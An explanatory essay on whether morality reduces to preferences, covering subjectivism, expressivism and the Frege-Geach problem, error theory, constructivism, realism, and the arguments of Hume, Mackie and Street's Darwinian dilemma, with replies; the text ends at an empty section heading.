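# Is morality only a matter of preference, and would people's values converge if they reflected?

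## What it means to say that morality comes down to preferences

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what people mean when they call an act wrong, whether such claims can be true, and what would make them true. One old answer, called the preference view here, is that moral values depend wholly on the evaluative attitudes of individuals, so things matter only because someone cares about them. Some who accept this view also predict that people who knew enough and thought hard enough would come to value much the same things, including the flourishing of every being that can feel. A person can accept either the view or the prediction without the other.

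Suppose Anna thinks it is wrong to farm chickens in cages and Ben thinks it is all right. Part of their disagreement is about facts, such as how much the birds suffer and what eggs would cost without cages. If they settled all the facts and still disagreed, what would make one of them right? Anna might point to her own horror at the cages, or to the fact that most people around her share it. Ben might reply that nothing makes either of them right. A third person might say that the cages are wrong and would still be wrong if everyone approved of them. Each of these answers has had serious defenders.

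In the narrow sense, to have a preference is to want one thing more than another. People who call morality a matter of preference usually mean evaluative attitudes more broadly, which are states of being for or against something and include desires, preferences, approval, commitments and judgments of value. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), distinguished liking from moral approval. Someone who likes a thing feels pleased when it prospers and disappointed when it doesn't, while someone who morally approves of it feels secure when it prospers and indignant or shocked when it fails. So someone can hold the preference view without treating Anna's objection to cages like a taste in ice cream, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, no professional philosopher equates the two.

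"Comes down to" is ambiguous as well. It could mean that moral words report attitudes. In that case, Anna's statement "caging hens is wrong" describes her own attitude, and a psychologist could check whether she has it. It could also mean that moral words express attitudes without reporting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* illustrates the difference by comparing saying "I dislike this" with booing, which shows dislike without stating anything. Or it could mean that attitudes determine which moral claims are true, whatever the words mean. For example, a diamond is worth $1,000 only because people value it at about that much. A jeweler who quotes that price is talking about the diamond, not about anyone's attitudes, but people's attitudes determine whether the jeweler is right.

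The word "depend" needs care too. Most people who object to the cages do so because the hens suffer, and although pain is a mental state, this objection does not commit them to the preference view. The philosopher Elizabeth Tropman has proposed a test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out: a moral fact is objective if it does not depend only on what some actual or imagined person believes or feels about the thing in question. Utilitarianism, the view that people ought to produce as much happiness as possible, passes this test because it makes an act's rightness also depend on how the act compares with the alternatives. Similarly, someone can believe that people ought to satisfy as many preferences as possible, and that no one's attitudes make this true.

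### Moral words as reports

For simple subjectivists, "cruelty is wrong" means "I disapprove of cruelty." Stevenson attributed a version of this view to Thomas Hobbes, for whom "good" would mean "desired by me." The theory is attractive because it allows moral claims to be true and lets people find out whether they are true through honest introspection. It is the simplest form of subjectivism, the view that moral claims can be true and that someone's attitudes make them true. Subjectivists disagree about whose attitudes count, and about whether the relevant attitudes are those people actually have or those they would have after reflection.

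The standard objection comes from the English philosopher G. E. Moore. In *Ethics* (1912), he argued that if a speaker who calls an act right is only reporting a feeling, then whenever the speaker has that feeling, the report is true and the act really is right. But people have opposite feelings about the same act, so the same act must often be both right and wrong. Moore added that two people who differ about an act would no more contradict each other than if one had said "I like sugar" and the other "I don't like sugar," since both statements can be true. Yet when Ben says the cages are fine, Anna thinks she is denying what he said.

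Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), accepted that consequence, which he thought also followed from his own theory. He held that people never really dispute about values. When one person calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, they go on to argue about facts, such as someone's motive, the effects of an action, or the circumstances. They hope that agreement on the facts will bring agreement in attitude, and it usually does, since most of them had the same moral education. When it doesn't, they run out of arguments and turn to abuse. This describes many real quarrels well, but it does little to explain the case of Anna and Ben, who have already settled the facts and would still say that they disagree.

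Stevenson had a better reply. Suppose two people are going out together tonight, and one wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony. Neither need believe anything false, but they still disagree, because each wants the other to give way. Stevenson called this disagreement in interest, as opposed to disagreement in belief. A simple subjectivist can likewise say that Anna and Ben both report their attitudes truly, and that those attitudes conflict because the same law will cover every farm. This explains why the argument is heated, but not why Anna says "that's false," since on the subjectivist's view what Ben said is true. Stevenson himself concluded that it is a mistake to treat moral sentences as mere reports.

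One kind of cultural relativism holds that "Cruelty is wrong" means that the speaker's society disapproves of cruelty, not just that the speaker does. This allows two members of the same society to contradict each other, but members of different societies still can't. Moore observed that a person may be certain that society does not approve of an act and still think it right, so thinking an act right can't be the same as thinking that society approves of it. The relativist's best answer is that dissenters appeal to what their society would approve of if it knew more. Stevenson considered a similar definition, on which "good" means what most people would approve of if they knew its nature and consequences. He objected that this still makes goodness a matter of majority opinion, and that an aristocrat who despises majority opinion understands the word "good" as well as any democrat.

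Relativism is easy to confuse with anti-realism, which denies that any moral truths hold independently of attitudes. Someone might think that duties differ from caste to caste and that this is simply how the universe is. That person is a relativist, because they think what is right varies with the group, but not an anti-realist, because they don't think it depends on anyone's approval.

### Moral words as expressions

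Expressivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes rather than report them. In Ayer's blunt version, telling someone "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" is like saying "You stole that money" in a peculiar tone of horror. The general claim that stealing money is wrong amounts to "Stealing money!!", where the exclamation marks convey disapproval, and it is neither true nor false. Ayer offered a test to distinguish this view from simple subjectivism, which treats moral sentences as reports of the speaker's feelings. Suppose someone says "Tolerance is a virtue" and another person answers "You don't approve of it." The answer contradicts the first speaker if they were reporting a feeling, but not if they were only expressing one.

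Stevenson put more weight on the hearer. He thought "This is good" has roughly the force of "I do like this; do so as well," but works by suggestion, whereas a command appeals to the hearer's conscious effort. He compared the difference between older theories and his own to the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it. In one of his examples, a munitions maker declares that war is a good thing. If the man meant only that most people approve of war, he would back down once someone proved that they don't. More likely, he would insist harder, because he would have more people to win over. On this account, Anna and Ben disagree because they have opposed attitudes and each is trying to change the other's. Expressivists can also explain why people who sincerely call an act wrong tend to avoid it, since disapproval moves people to act and a belief alone may not.

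Their hardest problem is with sentences in which a moral word appears but nobody is approving or disapproving of anything. Take this argument:

1. Cruelty is wrong.
2. If cruelty is wrong, then paying others to be cruel is wrong.
3. So paying others to be cruel is wrong.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. But a person can assert the second line without minding cruelty at all, so the words "cruelty is wrong" vent a feeling in line 1 but not in line 2. If venting that feeling was all they meant, their meaning has changed between the lines, and the argument fails just as it would if "bank" meant a river bank in one line and a savings bank in the next. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, stated the principle behind the objection: a thought can keep exactly the same content whether or not anyone assents to it. According to Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*,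 Geach traced the point to the logician Gottlob Frege, which is why it is called the Frege–Geach problem, and John Searle raised the same objection independently in the 1960s.

The problem extends well beyond sentences containing "if." We usually explain a complex sentence by starting from what its simple parts are about. But if "wrong" works more like "dammit" than like "common," as Schroeder (2012) put it in *Frege–Geach problem*, then it isn't about anything in the way this explanation requires.

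The best-known reply is Simon Blackburn's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* describes in detail. Blackburn treated the "if" sentence as expressing an attitude toward combinations of attitudes. Someone who says "If lying is wrong, telling your little brother to lie is wrong" approves of letting disapproval of lying lead to disapproval of telling your little brother to lie. A person who has that attitude and disapproves of lying, but doesn't object to getting little brother to lie, has what Blackburn called "a fractured sensibility." This clash between attitudes plays the role of a logical contradiction. The reply is part of a larger project Blackburn named quasi-realism, which starts with attitudes alone and tries to justify speaking of moral truth as everyone else does. For Blackburn, then, "cruelty is wrong" expresses disapproval of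 cruelty and can also properly be called true.

Critics answer that a clash of attitudes is too weak to explain why moral claims contradict each other. It would be very odd to say "It is raining but I don't believe that it is", but the sentence could be true, so the speaker is confused without having contradicted himself. Negation raises a sharper problem. "Fred believes that murdering is wrong" can be negated in three ways: Fred may lack that belief, he may believe that *not* murdering is wrong, or he may believe that murdering is not wrong. "Fred disapproves of murdering" can be negated in only two: he may fail to disapprove of murdering, or he may disapprove of not murdering. There is no negation that matches the third belief, a settled view that murdering is permissible. The expressivist needs an attitude of that kind to show that "murdering is wrong" and "murdering is not wrong" conflict.

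Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons have simply postulated that the two sentences express incompatible attitudes, which to critics looks like restating the problem. James Dreier has suggested building the missing attitude out of preferences, provided there is a way to tell indifference from indecision. Others have argued that calling a sentence true merely repeats it, so moral sentences can be true without further assumptions and "if" needs no separate explanation. Dreier invented the word "hiyo" to challenge this argument. Its speakers first shout "Hiyo Bob!" to get Bob's attention and later say "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence is grammatical, but nobody knows what "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" would mean. These problems defeat Ayer's version of expressivism. Philosophers still dispute whether a more elaborate version can solve them, and every repair so far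 has had to add structure that a "boo" doesn't have.

If quasi-realism fully succeeded, it would be hard to distinguish from realism, because a quasi-realist could also say that "cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it." Any remaining difference would have to lie in how the two views explain such statements. The quasi-realist explains them entirely in terms of attitudes.

### Error theory, constructivism and realism

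J. L. Mackie, who coined the term "error theory" in 1977, agreed with realists about what moral sentences mean. "Cruelty is wrong" purports to state a fact, namely that cruelty breaks a demand that binds people whatever they want. Mackie claimed that no such demands exist, so the sentence is untrue, much as "God loves you" is untrue if atheists are right. It doesn't follow that cruelty is permissible, because permissibility is also a moral property, and on his view nothing has moral properties. Opponents can deny that moral talk commits us to such demands, or deny that the demands are too strange to exist. Error theorists are anti-realists, but strictly they reject the preference view, because they think preferences can't make a moral claim true. People who say that morality is "just preferences" sometimes mean that there are no moral facts, only preferences.

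Constructivists hold that things have value because people value them, not the other way around. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* presents this as an answer to a secular form of the question in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. They also hold that a procedure determines a person's reasons, which are whatever the person's attitudes would support once those attitudes met formal conditions such as consistency and coherence. On this view, "Cruelty is wrong" is true if the procedure leads to a rejection of cruelty.

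Constructivists disagree about whether everyone would arrive at the same moral reasons. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard argue that the formal conditions of agency lead to the same moral reasons from any starting point, even a tyrant's. Humean constructivists such as Sharon Street think that the result depends heavily on what a person valued to begin with, and Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who valued torture above everything, would have no reason to refrain from it. Many people find that conclusion hard to accept. Kantians avoid it, but critics suspect that they tacitly assume some realism. Other constructivists limit their accounts to one part of ethics. John Rawls gave such an account of justice, and T. M. Scanlon gave one of right and wrong while apparently remaining a realist about the reasons on which it rests.

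Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what attitudes anyone has, or would have after reflection. Naturalist realists think wrongness is a property that science can study. If it were the property of causing needless suffering, for example, someone who said "cruelty is wrong" would be saying that cruelty has that property. Non-naturalist realists such as Moore think wrongness is a distinct kind of property that no description in other terms can capture. Moore's main argument for this, the open-question argument, applies to any proposed definition. If "good" meant "pleasant," it would make no sense to grant that something is pleasant and then ask whether it is good. It does make sense, so "good" must mean something else.

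Naturalists usually reply that "water" and "H2O" are also different concepts, yet they refer to the same substance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) traces several further replies on both sides and finds no consensus. Moore's open-question argument also counts against defining "good" as "what I approve of," because people can wonder whether they approve of the right things. Ayer used almost the same point to reject simple subjectivism. Stevenson gave an expressivist explanation of why the question stays open. He held that someone who asks whether a thing is good is asking for influence, and a person can still want influence after learning every fact about the thing.

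### Being right and coming to agree

All these positions concern what, if anything, makes moral claims true. Whether people would come to agree is a separate question. The online essay *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* distinguishes whether there is a real truth about morality from which values people would accept if each of them heard many arguments and revised their views in ways they endorsed. The second question is about human psychology, and evidence can bear on it. For each of the four combinations of views on truth and agreement, the essay names someone who might hold it.

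| | Reflection would bring people to agree | Reflection would leave people apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are** | A naturalist realist who thinks that moral inquiry, like other inquiry, leads people to the facts | A non-naturalist realist who thinks that one set of values is correct and that many people would never come to accept it |
| **No moral truths hold independently of attitudes** | A Kantian constructivist who thinks that consistent reasoning leads everyone to the same principles | A Humean constructivist who thinks that people start from different values and that consistency won't remove the difference |

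The top right cell, realism without convergence, is a consistent position. If moral facts are independent of what people think, everyone could be wrong about them, and realism itself doesn't guarantee that people will find them by thinking carefully. The bottom left cell, convergence without realism, is also consistent. People's attitudes could come to match because they share enough of their psychology, or because reasoning itself constrains them enough, even if there are no independent moral facts.

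Expressivists and error theorists fit in either cell of the bottom row, and Stevenson's examples show why. Many disagreements in interest rest on disagreements in belief, which facts can settle. The person who wanted to go to the symphony may change sides on hearing that Garbo is playing at the cinema. Other disagreements would remain however much people learned. Stevenson imagines two people arguing over a public dole, one sympathetic by temperament and the other cold, who know every consequence it would have and still disagree. The sympathetic one may yet win the other over with a moving enough description of the sufferings of the poor, though Stevenson counts that as persuasion and not as a rational method. He saw little reason to think that facts could settle every moral dispute, but how many they could settle depends on what people are like, and his theory of moral language doesn't answer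 that.

It follows that two common inferences are weak: that there is no moral truth because people keep disagreeing, and that there is one because they eventually agree. If every human liked sugar, we would learn something about human tongues, but not whether sweetness is good apart from them. The essay goes further and claims that the question of moral truth makes no difference to what anyone does. A realist need not accept that. If there are moral facts that don't depend on people's attitudes, everyone could agree and still be wrong, and someone who takes that possibility seriously has a reason to keep inquiring after the disagreement ends.

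The two questions are connected for some subjectivists, who hold that each person's reflective attitudes determine what is right for that person. If Anna's and Ben's attitudes would differ on reflection, the cages are wrong relative to her and acceptable relative to him, and Moore's sugar problem returns. If their attitudes would agree, there is a single answer that both of them can get right or wrong, though it still depends only on their attitudes.

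## The arguments that values depend on the people who hold them

If moral realists are right, the cages could be wrong even if everyone approved of them and would still approve after any amount of thought. The best-known arguments against realism are based on the way moral judgments move people to act, the variety of moral codes, the strangeness of the facts that realists believe in, and human evolution.

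### Hume's argument from motivation

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), that people can't tell right from wrong by reasoning alone:

1. Moral judgments influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone can't influence what people feel or do.
3. So moral judgments are not conclusions of reason alone.

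Hume thought everyday life supports the first premise. People do things because they think them a duty and avoid things they think unjust, and nobody would bother to teach moral rules that didn't affect how people act. He based the second premise on the view that reason finds out what is true or false, and that only something that represents the world can be true or false. A desire or an action doesn't represent anything, so reason can't contradict it. Reason can still guide a desire by showing that something desirable exists or how to get it.

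Both kinds of guidance can go wrong. In Hume's example, someone sees a fruit in the distance, mistakenly thinks it delicious, and then picks a bad way of reaching it. Hume argued that immorality can't consist in such mistakes of fact, because they call for pity more than blame. He also argued that a mistake about what is right can't be what makes acts wrong in the first place, because there must already be a right and a wrong to be mistaken about. A realist can agree, because realists also think there must be a right and a wrong before anyone can be mistaken about them.

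Hume also argued that wrongness can't consist in relations between the parties that reason could discover. When a sapling outgrows and kills the oak it came from, he said, the relations are the same as when a child murders a parent, but nobody thinks the sapling guilty. The obvious objection is that the child has a will and the sapling doesn't, but Hume replied that a will is just a different cause of the same relations. It isn't clear why a realist should have to ignore causes, though. A deliberate killing differs from an accidental one mainly in its cause, and most people think that matters a great deal to guilt.

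The usual reply to the main argument is that some people make moral judgments and feel no motivation to act on them. Suppose Ben comes to agree that the cages are wrong but keeps buying the same eggs without any unease. Or suppose a severely depressed woman still believes that she ought to visit a sick friend but can't bring herself to care. If such people are possible, a moral judgment motivates only when combined with a desire to do what is right, much as a belief about fruit motivates only someone who is hungry. Most people learn early to want to do right, which would explain why judgment and motivation usually go together. Hume himself distinguished knowing virtue from conforming the will to it, and he challenged his opponents to show that the two must go together. A realist who thinks that people can have one without the other doesn't need to meet this challenge.

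Hume's defenders say that Ben hasn't really made the judgment and is only repeating what other people call wrong. This is hard to settle without already knowing what a moral judgment is. But *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a Harvard course handout, describes other problems with the claim that moral judgments necessarily move people. The motive might be vanishingly small, in which case it explains very little. And many judgments have no obvious motive attached. For example, it is unclear what someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required should feel moved to do.

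If Hume's argument works, it supports expressivism, because it implies that moral judgments are partly attitudes. But it doesn't directly show that there are no independent moral facts. Anna's judgment about the cages could be partly a feeling, and something about the cages could still make that feeling correct.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

Mackie (1977), in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*, attacked the facts themselves. One of his two main arguments begins with the differences between moral codes:

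1. Moral codes differ from one society to another.
2. The hypothesis that the codes reflect ways of life explains these differences better than the hypothesis that they express perceptions of objective values.
3. So there is some reason to doubt that there are objective values.

Mackie's standard example is marriage. As *Mackie's Argument from Relativity*, on the study site Philosophy Level, explains it, people in monogamous societies approve of monogamy because it is how they live, not because they first discovered that it is good. In a different society, they would probably have approved of something else. Mackie thought a realist has to say instead that most societies have perceived the truth about such matters, but that their perceptions were "seriously inadequate and badly distorted."

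This argument is about what best explains moral disagreement. People can disagree about a question that has a true answer, as they did for centuries about whether the earth moves, but pointing this out isn't enough to answer the argument, because Mackie's point was that moral disagreement is different. *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes from Pomona College, gives a crude version of the contrast, that every culture agrees on physics and mathematics while they go on disagreeing about ethics.

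Self-interest is another possible reason for that difference. Ben saves money if the cages are all right, while hardly anyone has a stake in the mass of the electron. Another is that many moral disagreements are disagreements about facts. A society that believes curses can kill may punish cursing as murder, and its neighbors may find this barbaric, yet both condemn murder. The same principle can also require different things in different circumstances, such as in a desert and in a city. A defender of Mackie can answer that people seldom work out their views on marriage from a general principle and a set of facts, but react to polygamy directly, in a way that depends on what they grew up with. Cross-cultural surveys offer some evidence about how much moral disagreement would remain if people agreed on the facts.

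The argument also has a gap. People learn medicine from their society too, and many societies have taught bad medicine, but that doesn't show that there are no facts about what cures a fever. To conclude that there are no objective values, Mackie needs the further claim that the influences on moral codes have nothing to do with moral truth. Street later defended a similar claim about the influence of evolution rather than culture.

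### Mackie's argument from queerness

Mackie's other argument concerns what objective values would have to be like. He thought they would have to be "objectively prescriptive," meaning roughly that they would tell people what to do whatever those people wanted. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* gives the usual reading, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral obligations, if there are any, are objectively prescriptive.
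2. Nothing is objectively prescriptive.
3. So there are no moral obligations.

*Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* rejects this reading, arguing that Mackie never held that moral values must be objective to exist. If so, he concluded only that there are no *objective* values, which leaves room for values that depend on people.

Mackie argued that objective prescriptions would be too strange to exist. In a passage that Philosophy A Level quotes, he wrote that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe," and that knowing about them would take a special faculty of moral perception. We find out the height of a table by looking and measuring, but nothing similar seems to work for wrongness. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare adds a puzzle about what connects moral facts to ordinary ones. If an act is wrong because it causes terrible pain, its wrongness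 doesn't follow from the pain by logic or from the meanings of the words. But the connection isn't a coincidence either, since two farms alike in every other respect could hardly differ in whether they do wrong.

How strange this is depends on what "prescriptive" means. If it means that anyone who recognizes an obligation must feel moved by it, realists can deny that obligations have this power, and the unmoved Ben is again a possible counterexample. If it means that obligations give people reasons to act regardless of what they want, realists can't easily give up that claim, so they usually look for what Mackie called "companions in guilt," other things that would be just as strange but that hardly anyone is willing to deny.

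The most discussed companions are the norms of belief. The moon lacks conditions that intelligent life as we know it needs, such as liquid water. That is a reason to believe that no intelligent creatures live there, and it seems to be a reason even for someone who would love to believe otherwise. So a fact counts in favor of a belief regardless of what anyone wants, which is very like what Mackie found incredible in ethics. *The Argument from Queerness*, an encyclopedia article, makes the same comparison with the laws of logic, and notes that people who use Mackie's argument don't normally deny that there are objective reasons for belief. Denying this would be awkward for them, since they think other people ought to accept the argument's conclusion because of its premises.

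Street accepts the comparison and concludes that reasons for belief depend on attitudes too. A second course handout, Harvard's *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), reconstructs the argument with the example of a man who announces that the moon has intelligent inhabitants. He grants that conditions there make intelligent life unlikely, but he counts only amusing considerations as reasons for belief. In Street's view, treating evidence as a reason is part of what believing is, so the man has no belief about the moon, rather than a mistaken view of his reasons. If no believer can go badly wrong about the norm of treating evidence as a reason, that norm isn't independent of believers.

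The handout's objection is that the man might ignore evidence about the moon but still respond to evidence on other subjects. He could weigh the evidence on whether evidence gives people reasons for belief, and wrongly conclude that it doesn't. That would be a genuine false belief about the norm, and Street's argument requires that he can't have one. Another problem is that Street discusses only inductive evidence, and realists have a better case with deduction. Someone who accepts that all hens feel pain and that this bird is a hen surely has a reason to accept that this bird feels pain, whatever they care about.

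The comparison shows that a requirement can bind people regardless of what they want without being absurd, but it doesn't show that moral obligations bind people in this way. Beliefs have a natural standard of success, which is truth, and it is much less obvious that actions have one.

The British philosopher Timothy Williamson has a more radical reply, which denies that there is anything strange to explain. *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (Williamson 2021) uses a theory from logic and semantics on which two descriptions pick out the same property if they apply to the same things in every possible situation, as "three-sided figure" and "three-angled figure" do. If torturing children for fun is wrong in every possible situation, then "torturing children for fun" and "wrongly torturing children for fun" are different words for the same property, and nobody finds that property metaphysically mysterious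 when it is described the first way.

Williamson also argues that error theorists have a problem with negation. They deny that torturing for fun is always impermissible. By ordinary logic, it follows that torturing for fun is sometimes permissible, which is another moral claim they want to deny. If an act isn't impermissible, "not impermissible" is true of it, just as "not haunted" is true of a house that isn't haunted. To avoid the contradiction, error theorists would have to treat "impermissible" as gibberish, which it plainly isn't. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who holds that no moral claim is true, but less of one for someone who denies only that values are objective. Williamson grants that the theory of properties is controversial. The theory also doesn't explain how to find out which acts are wrong, so the puzzle about moral knowledge remains.

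### Street's Darwinian dilemma

That puzzle is the center of the most influential recent argument, from Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. It covers all values, moral and otherwise, and can be put like this:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on people's evaluative attitudes.
2. If some evaluative truths are independent of those attitudes, then selection either had no relation to these truths or led people toward them.
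3. If it had no relation to them, most evaluative judgments are probably false.
4. If it led people toward them, this must be because grasping the truths helped our ancestors to reproduce, and that is a bad scientific explanation.
5. It is far-fetched that most evaluative judgments are false.
6. So no evaluative truths are independent of people's attitudes.

For the first premise, Street compares six judgments that people make in nearly all times and places with six that they could have made.

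| Common judgment | Reversed counterpart |
|---|---|
| That an act would help me survive counts in favor of it | That an act would help me survive counts against it |
| I have reason to do what is good for my family | I have reason to avoid what is good for my family |
| I owe more to my own children than to strangers | I owe more to strangers than to my own children |
| If you treat me well, I should treat you well | If you treat me well, I should harm you |
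| Altruists deserve praise and reward | Altruists deserve dislike and punishment |
| If you harm me on purpose, I should avoid you or want you punished | If you harm me on purpose, I should seek you out and reward you |

Evolution could explain why people make the judgments on the left. Creatures attracted to danger would walk off cliffs and die. Helping relatives spreads the genes they share with the helper, and returning favors is beneficial when others do the same. Chimpanzees show some of the same tendencies. They seem to feel drawn to help others that have groomed them or shared food with them.

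Street argues that natural selection influenced our value judgments indirectly, rather than by making us inherit a judgment such as "I ought to return favors." Selection worked on simpler tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, long before anyone could put a judgment into words, and these tendencies then shaped the judgments. Culture and reflection also shaped our judgments, and people can disown a tendency once they notice it. But if humans had evolved like lions, males might feel that they should kill other males' young, and females might not hold it against them. If we had evolved like the social insects, we might see our own survival as good only so far as it served the colony. Street admits that this account is partly speculative and rests the argument on the assumption that it is roughly right.

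If there are independent values and selection had nothing to do with them, then our position, in Street's comparison, is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. So many values are possible that it would be an astonishing coincidence if the ones that helped our ancestors have children were also the true ones.

A realist may answer that reflection can guide us toward the truth, since people have been reflecting on their values for thousands of years and have changed many of them. Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence, but points out that it always works by testing some evaluative judgments against others. If nearly all of the judgments people started with are unreliable, they are testing unreliable judgments against one another, and making those judgments more coherent won't bring them closer to the truth.

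The alternative is that selection led people to the truth. The English philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that humans might owe their success to an ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs owe theirs to speed. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that competes with the adaptive link account. On the second account, evaluative judgments helped our ancestors by connecting situations with useful responses, like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface or the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap on an insect. People who feel they have a reason to return favors will do so and gain from the exchange, whether or not they really have such a reason.

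Two of Street's three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account are that it is simpler and clearer. It is simpler because it doesn't assume that independent values exist. It is clearer because it avoids having to explain how detecting moral truths would have helped anybody survive. An animal that can't detect a fire may burn, but a moral truth can't physically injure anyone. Many truths are useless to an animal. Most animals, for example, don't need to know about very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, and a sense organ for them would waste energy.

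The third reason is that the adaptive link account explains much more than the tracking account does. It explains why people care most about survival, children and allies, and why they tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, a widespread tendency that many people now reject. The tracking account has trouble explaining this tendency, since it is hard to claim that people acquired it because outsiders really do matter less. The adaptive link account also explains why nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it, while the only explanation available on the tracking account is that it isn't a reason.

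Anti-realists escape the dilemma by holding that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes. If it does, it makes sense that the attitudes natural selection first gave people overlap with what is valuable. People can still make mistakes about what is valuable. On the constructivist version, someone who thinks outsiders matter less is wrong if they would give up that judgment after making all their judgments fit together.

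### Replies to the dilemma

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends tracking directly. Artiga points out that the dilemma is supposed to show what follows if realism is true, so tracking can't be faulted for assuming that there are moral facts. Doubts about whether moral facts can have effects are also old doubts about realism, and evolutionary theory doesn't strengthen them. Similarly, someone who has already argued that angels are an unnecessary hypothesis doesn't gain a second argument by adding that it is unnecessary to suppose that beliefs about angels track real angels.

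Artiga also denies that the two accounts compete. Cockroaches have tiny hairs that sense moving air, and they run away when the air moves in a way that usually means a predator. To explain why this system evolved, a biologist has to mention both that the signal was often correct and that running was useful. Moral judgments could likewise have spread because they were often true and led to useful behavior.

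This answers the charge that a tracking account is redundant in principle. But we can say what the cockroach's signal tracks and why tracking it helps, since a cockroach that ran at random would get eaten. In the moral case, the fact that children die without care already explains why caring for them was useful. Unless the moral fact is itself a natural fact of this sort, it adds nothing to the explanation. Artiga claims to have shown only that the objections to the tracking account fail, not that the account is true.

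Williamson describes a kind of value, which he calls parochial, that the dilemma seems to threaten much less. When a leopard chases an impala, a catch would be good for the leopard and bad for the impala. Both evaluations are correct, and what nourishes or kills an animal doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Williamson thinks people may be able to start from parochial values and reason toward less parochial ones, as physicists started from a human point of view and arrived at universal laws. He also thinks general facts about evolution set no limit on how far this can go. Street's worry about contaminated tools applies fully to this reasoning, because physicists can test a theory against measurements, and it is unclear what would play that role in ethics.

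Other realists accept that selection led people toward the truth but deny that anyone had to perceive it. Their explanations are called third-factor accounts because each involves a third thing that both helped our ancestors reproduce and makes a moral judgment true. The 2013 Harvard handout traces the idea to Robert Nozick, who observed in 1981 that helping one's children increases one's descendants through the same features that make it ethical. In David Enoch's version, the third thing is survival, which is good and is favored by selection.

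In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune considers two cases. In the first, pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain is usually bad. Natural selection led people to value nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and social standing largely by making them enjoy these things. So what people came to value is usually good, because they enjoy it, and their ancestors needed no insight into ethics. In the second case, pleasure is not usually good, or pain is not usually bad. Then a great many ordinary beliefs are false, such as the belief that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, and a realist who concludes that most evaluative beliefs are false would be correct.

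The account covers only the values that came to us through pleasure and pain. Skarsaune replies that the other evolved tendencies are weaker, since Christian ethics rejects retaliation, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject favoring the in-group. These examples show that people can reject such tendencies, but not how often they do. The assumption about pain is also modest, namely that a hen's pain is bad for the hen. Whether this gives Ben a reason to do anything is a further question. Street denies even that pain is bad independently of the sufferer's attitude toward it.

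Harvard's handout reports two more general objections that Street makes to third-factor accounts. One is that evolution shaped the judgment that pleasure is good along with all the others, so the same problem arises for that judgment. The other is that the accounts are circular. Someone who doubts their eyesight gets no help from the thought "there are six chairs here, and evolution gave me the eyes that tell me so." They would get more help from learning that animals with accurate eyes tended to survive because animals bump into solid objects, eat them and get eaten by them. Street thinks third-factor accounts resemble the thought about the chairs.

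The handout disputes this comparison. A third-factor account, like the explanation of eyesight, combines particular claims into a general explanation of why a faculty is reliable. The explanation of eyesight is also circular, since biologists used their eyes to arrive at it. Similarly, a history book of unknown origin is no more trustworthy for having a chapter that says inspectors destroyed all the inaccurate books of its kind. If we can't show that our most basic faculties are reliable without relying on them, then ethics is in the same position as perception and logic. The handout suggests that realists should explain different moral judgments in different ways. On this view, selection led people away from the truth in some cases, perhaps including the judgment that incest is wrong in itself, and toward it in others, such as the judgment that pain is to be avoided. Some further moral judgments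 may be by-products of a general ability to reason. Street replies to by-product explanations that a specialized faculty for grasping moral truths is no more likely to arise by accident than the human eye. This reply is less convincing if the faculty is reason in general, which has many other uses.

Even if all these replies fail, the argument needs its fifth premise, that most evaluative judgments can't be false, to establish anti-realism. Without that premise, as Harvard's handout stresses, it shows only that either anti-realism or skepticism is true. A realist could conclude that there are independent values and that people know very little about them. That is hard to accept, because it would leave Anna with no good reason to trust her judgment that the cages are wrong. But anti-realism implies that the coherent Caligula would have no reason to stop torturing people, which is also hard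 to accept. Someone who finds this implication worse than widespread ignorance about values can grant the rest of Street's argument and remain a realist.

Anti-realists face a version of the problem too. If Anna's reasons depend on her attitudes, it is unsurprising that she is often right about her own reasons. But on Street's theory, Ben's reasons depend on Ben's attitudes, so anti-realists must explain why Anna would be any good at judging his reasons. One answer is that the two share an evolutionary history, so their attitudes are probably alike. The handout objects that this assumes more agreement than we find. Another answer is that Anna can study Ben's attitudes and work out his reasons from them. To do that, she must already know that reasons depend on attitudes, and she would have to defend that claim without relying on intuitions that evolution may have shaped.

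### Dependence and agreement

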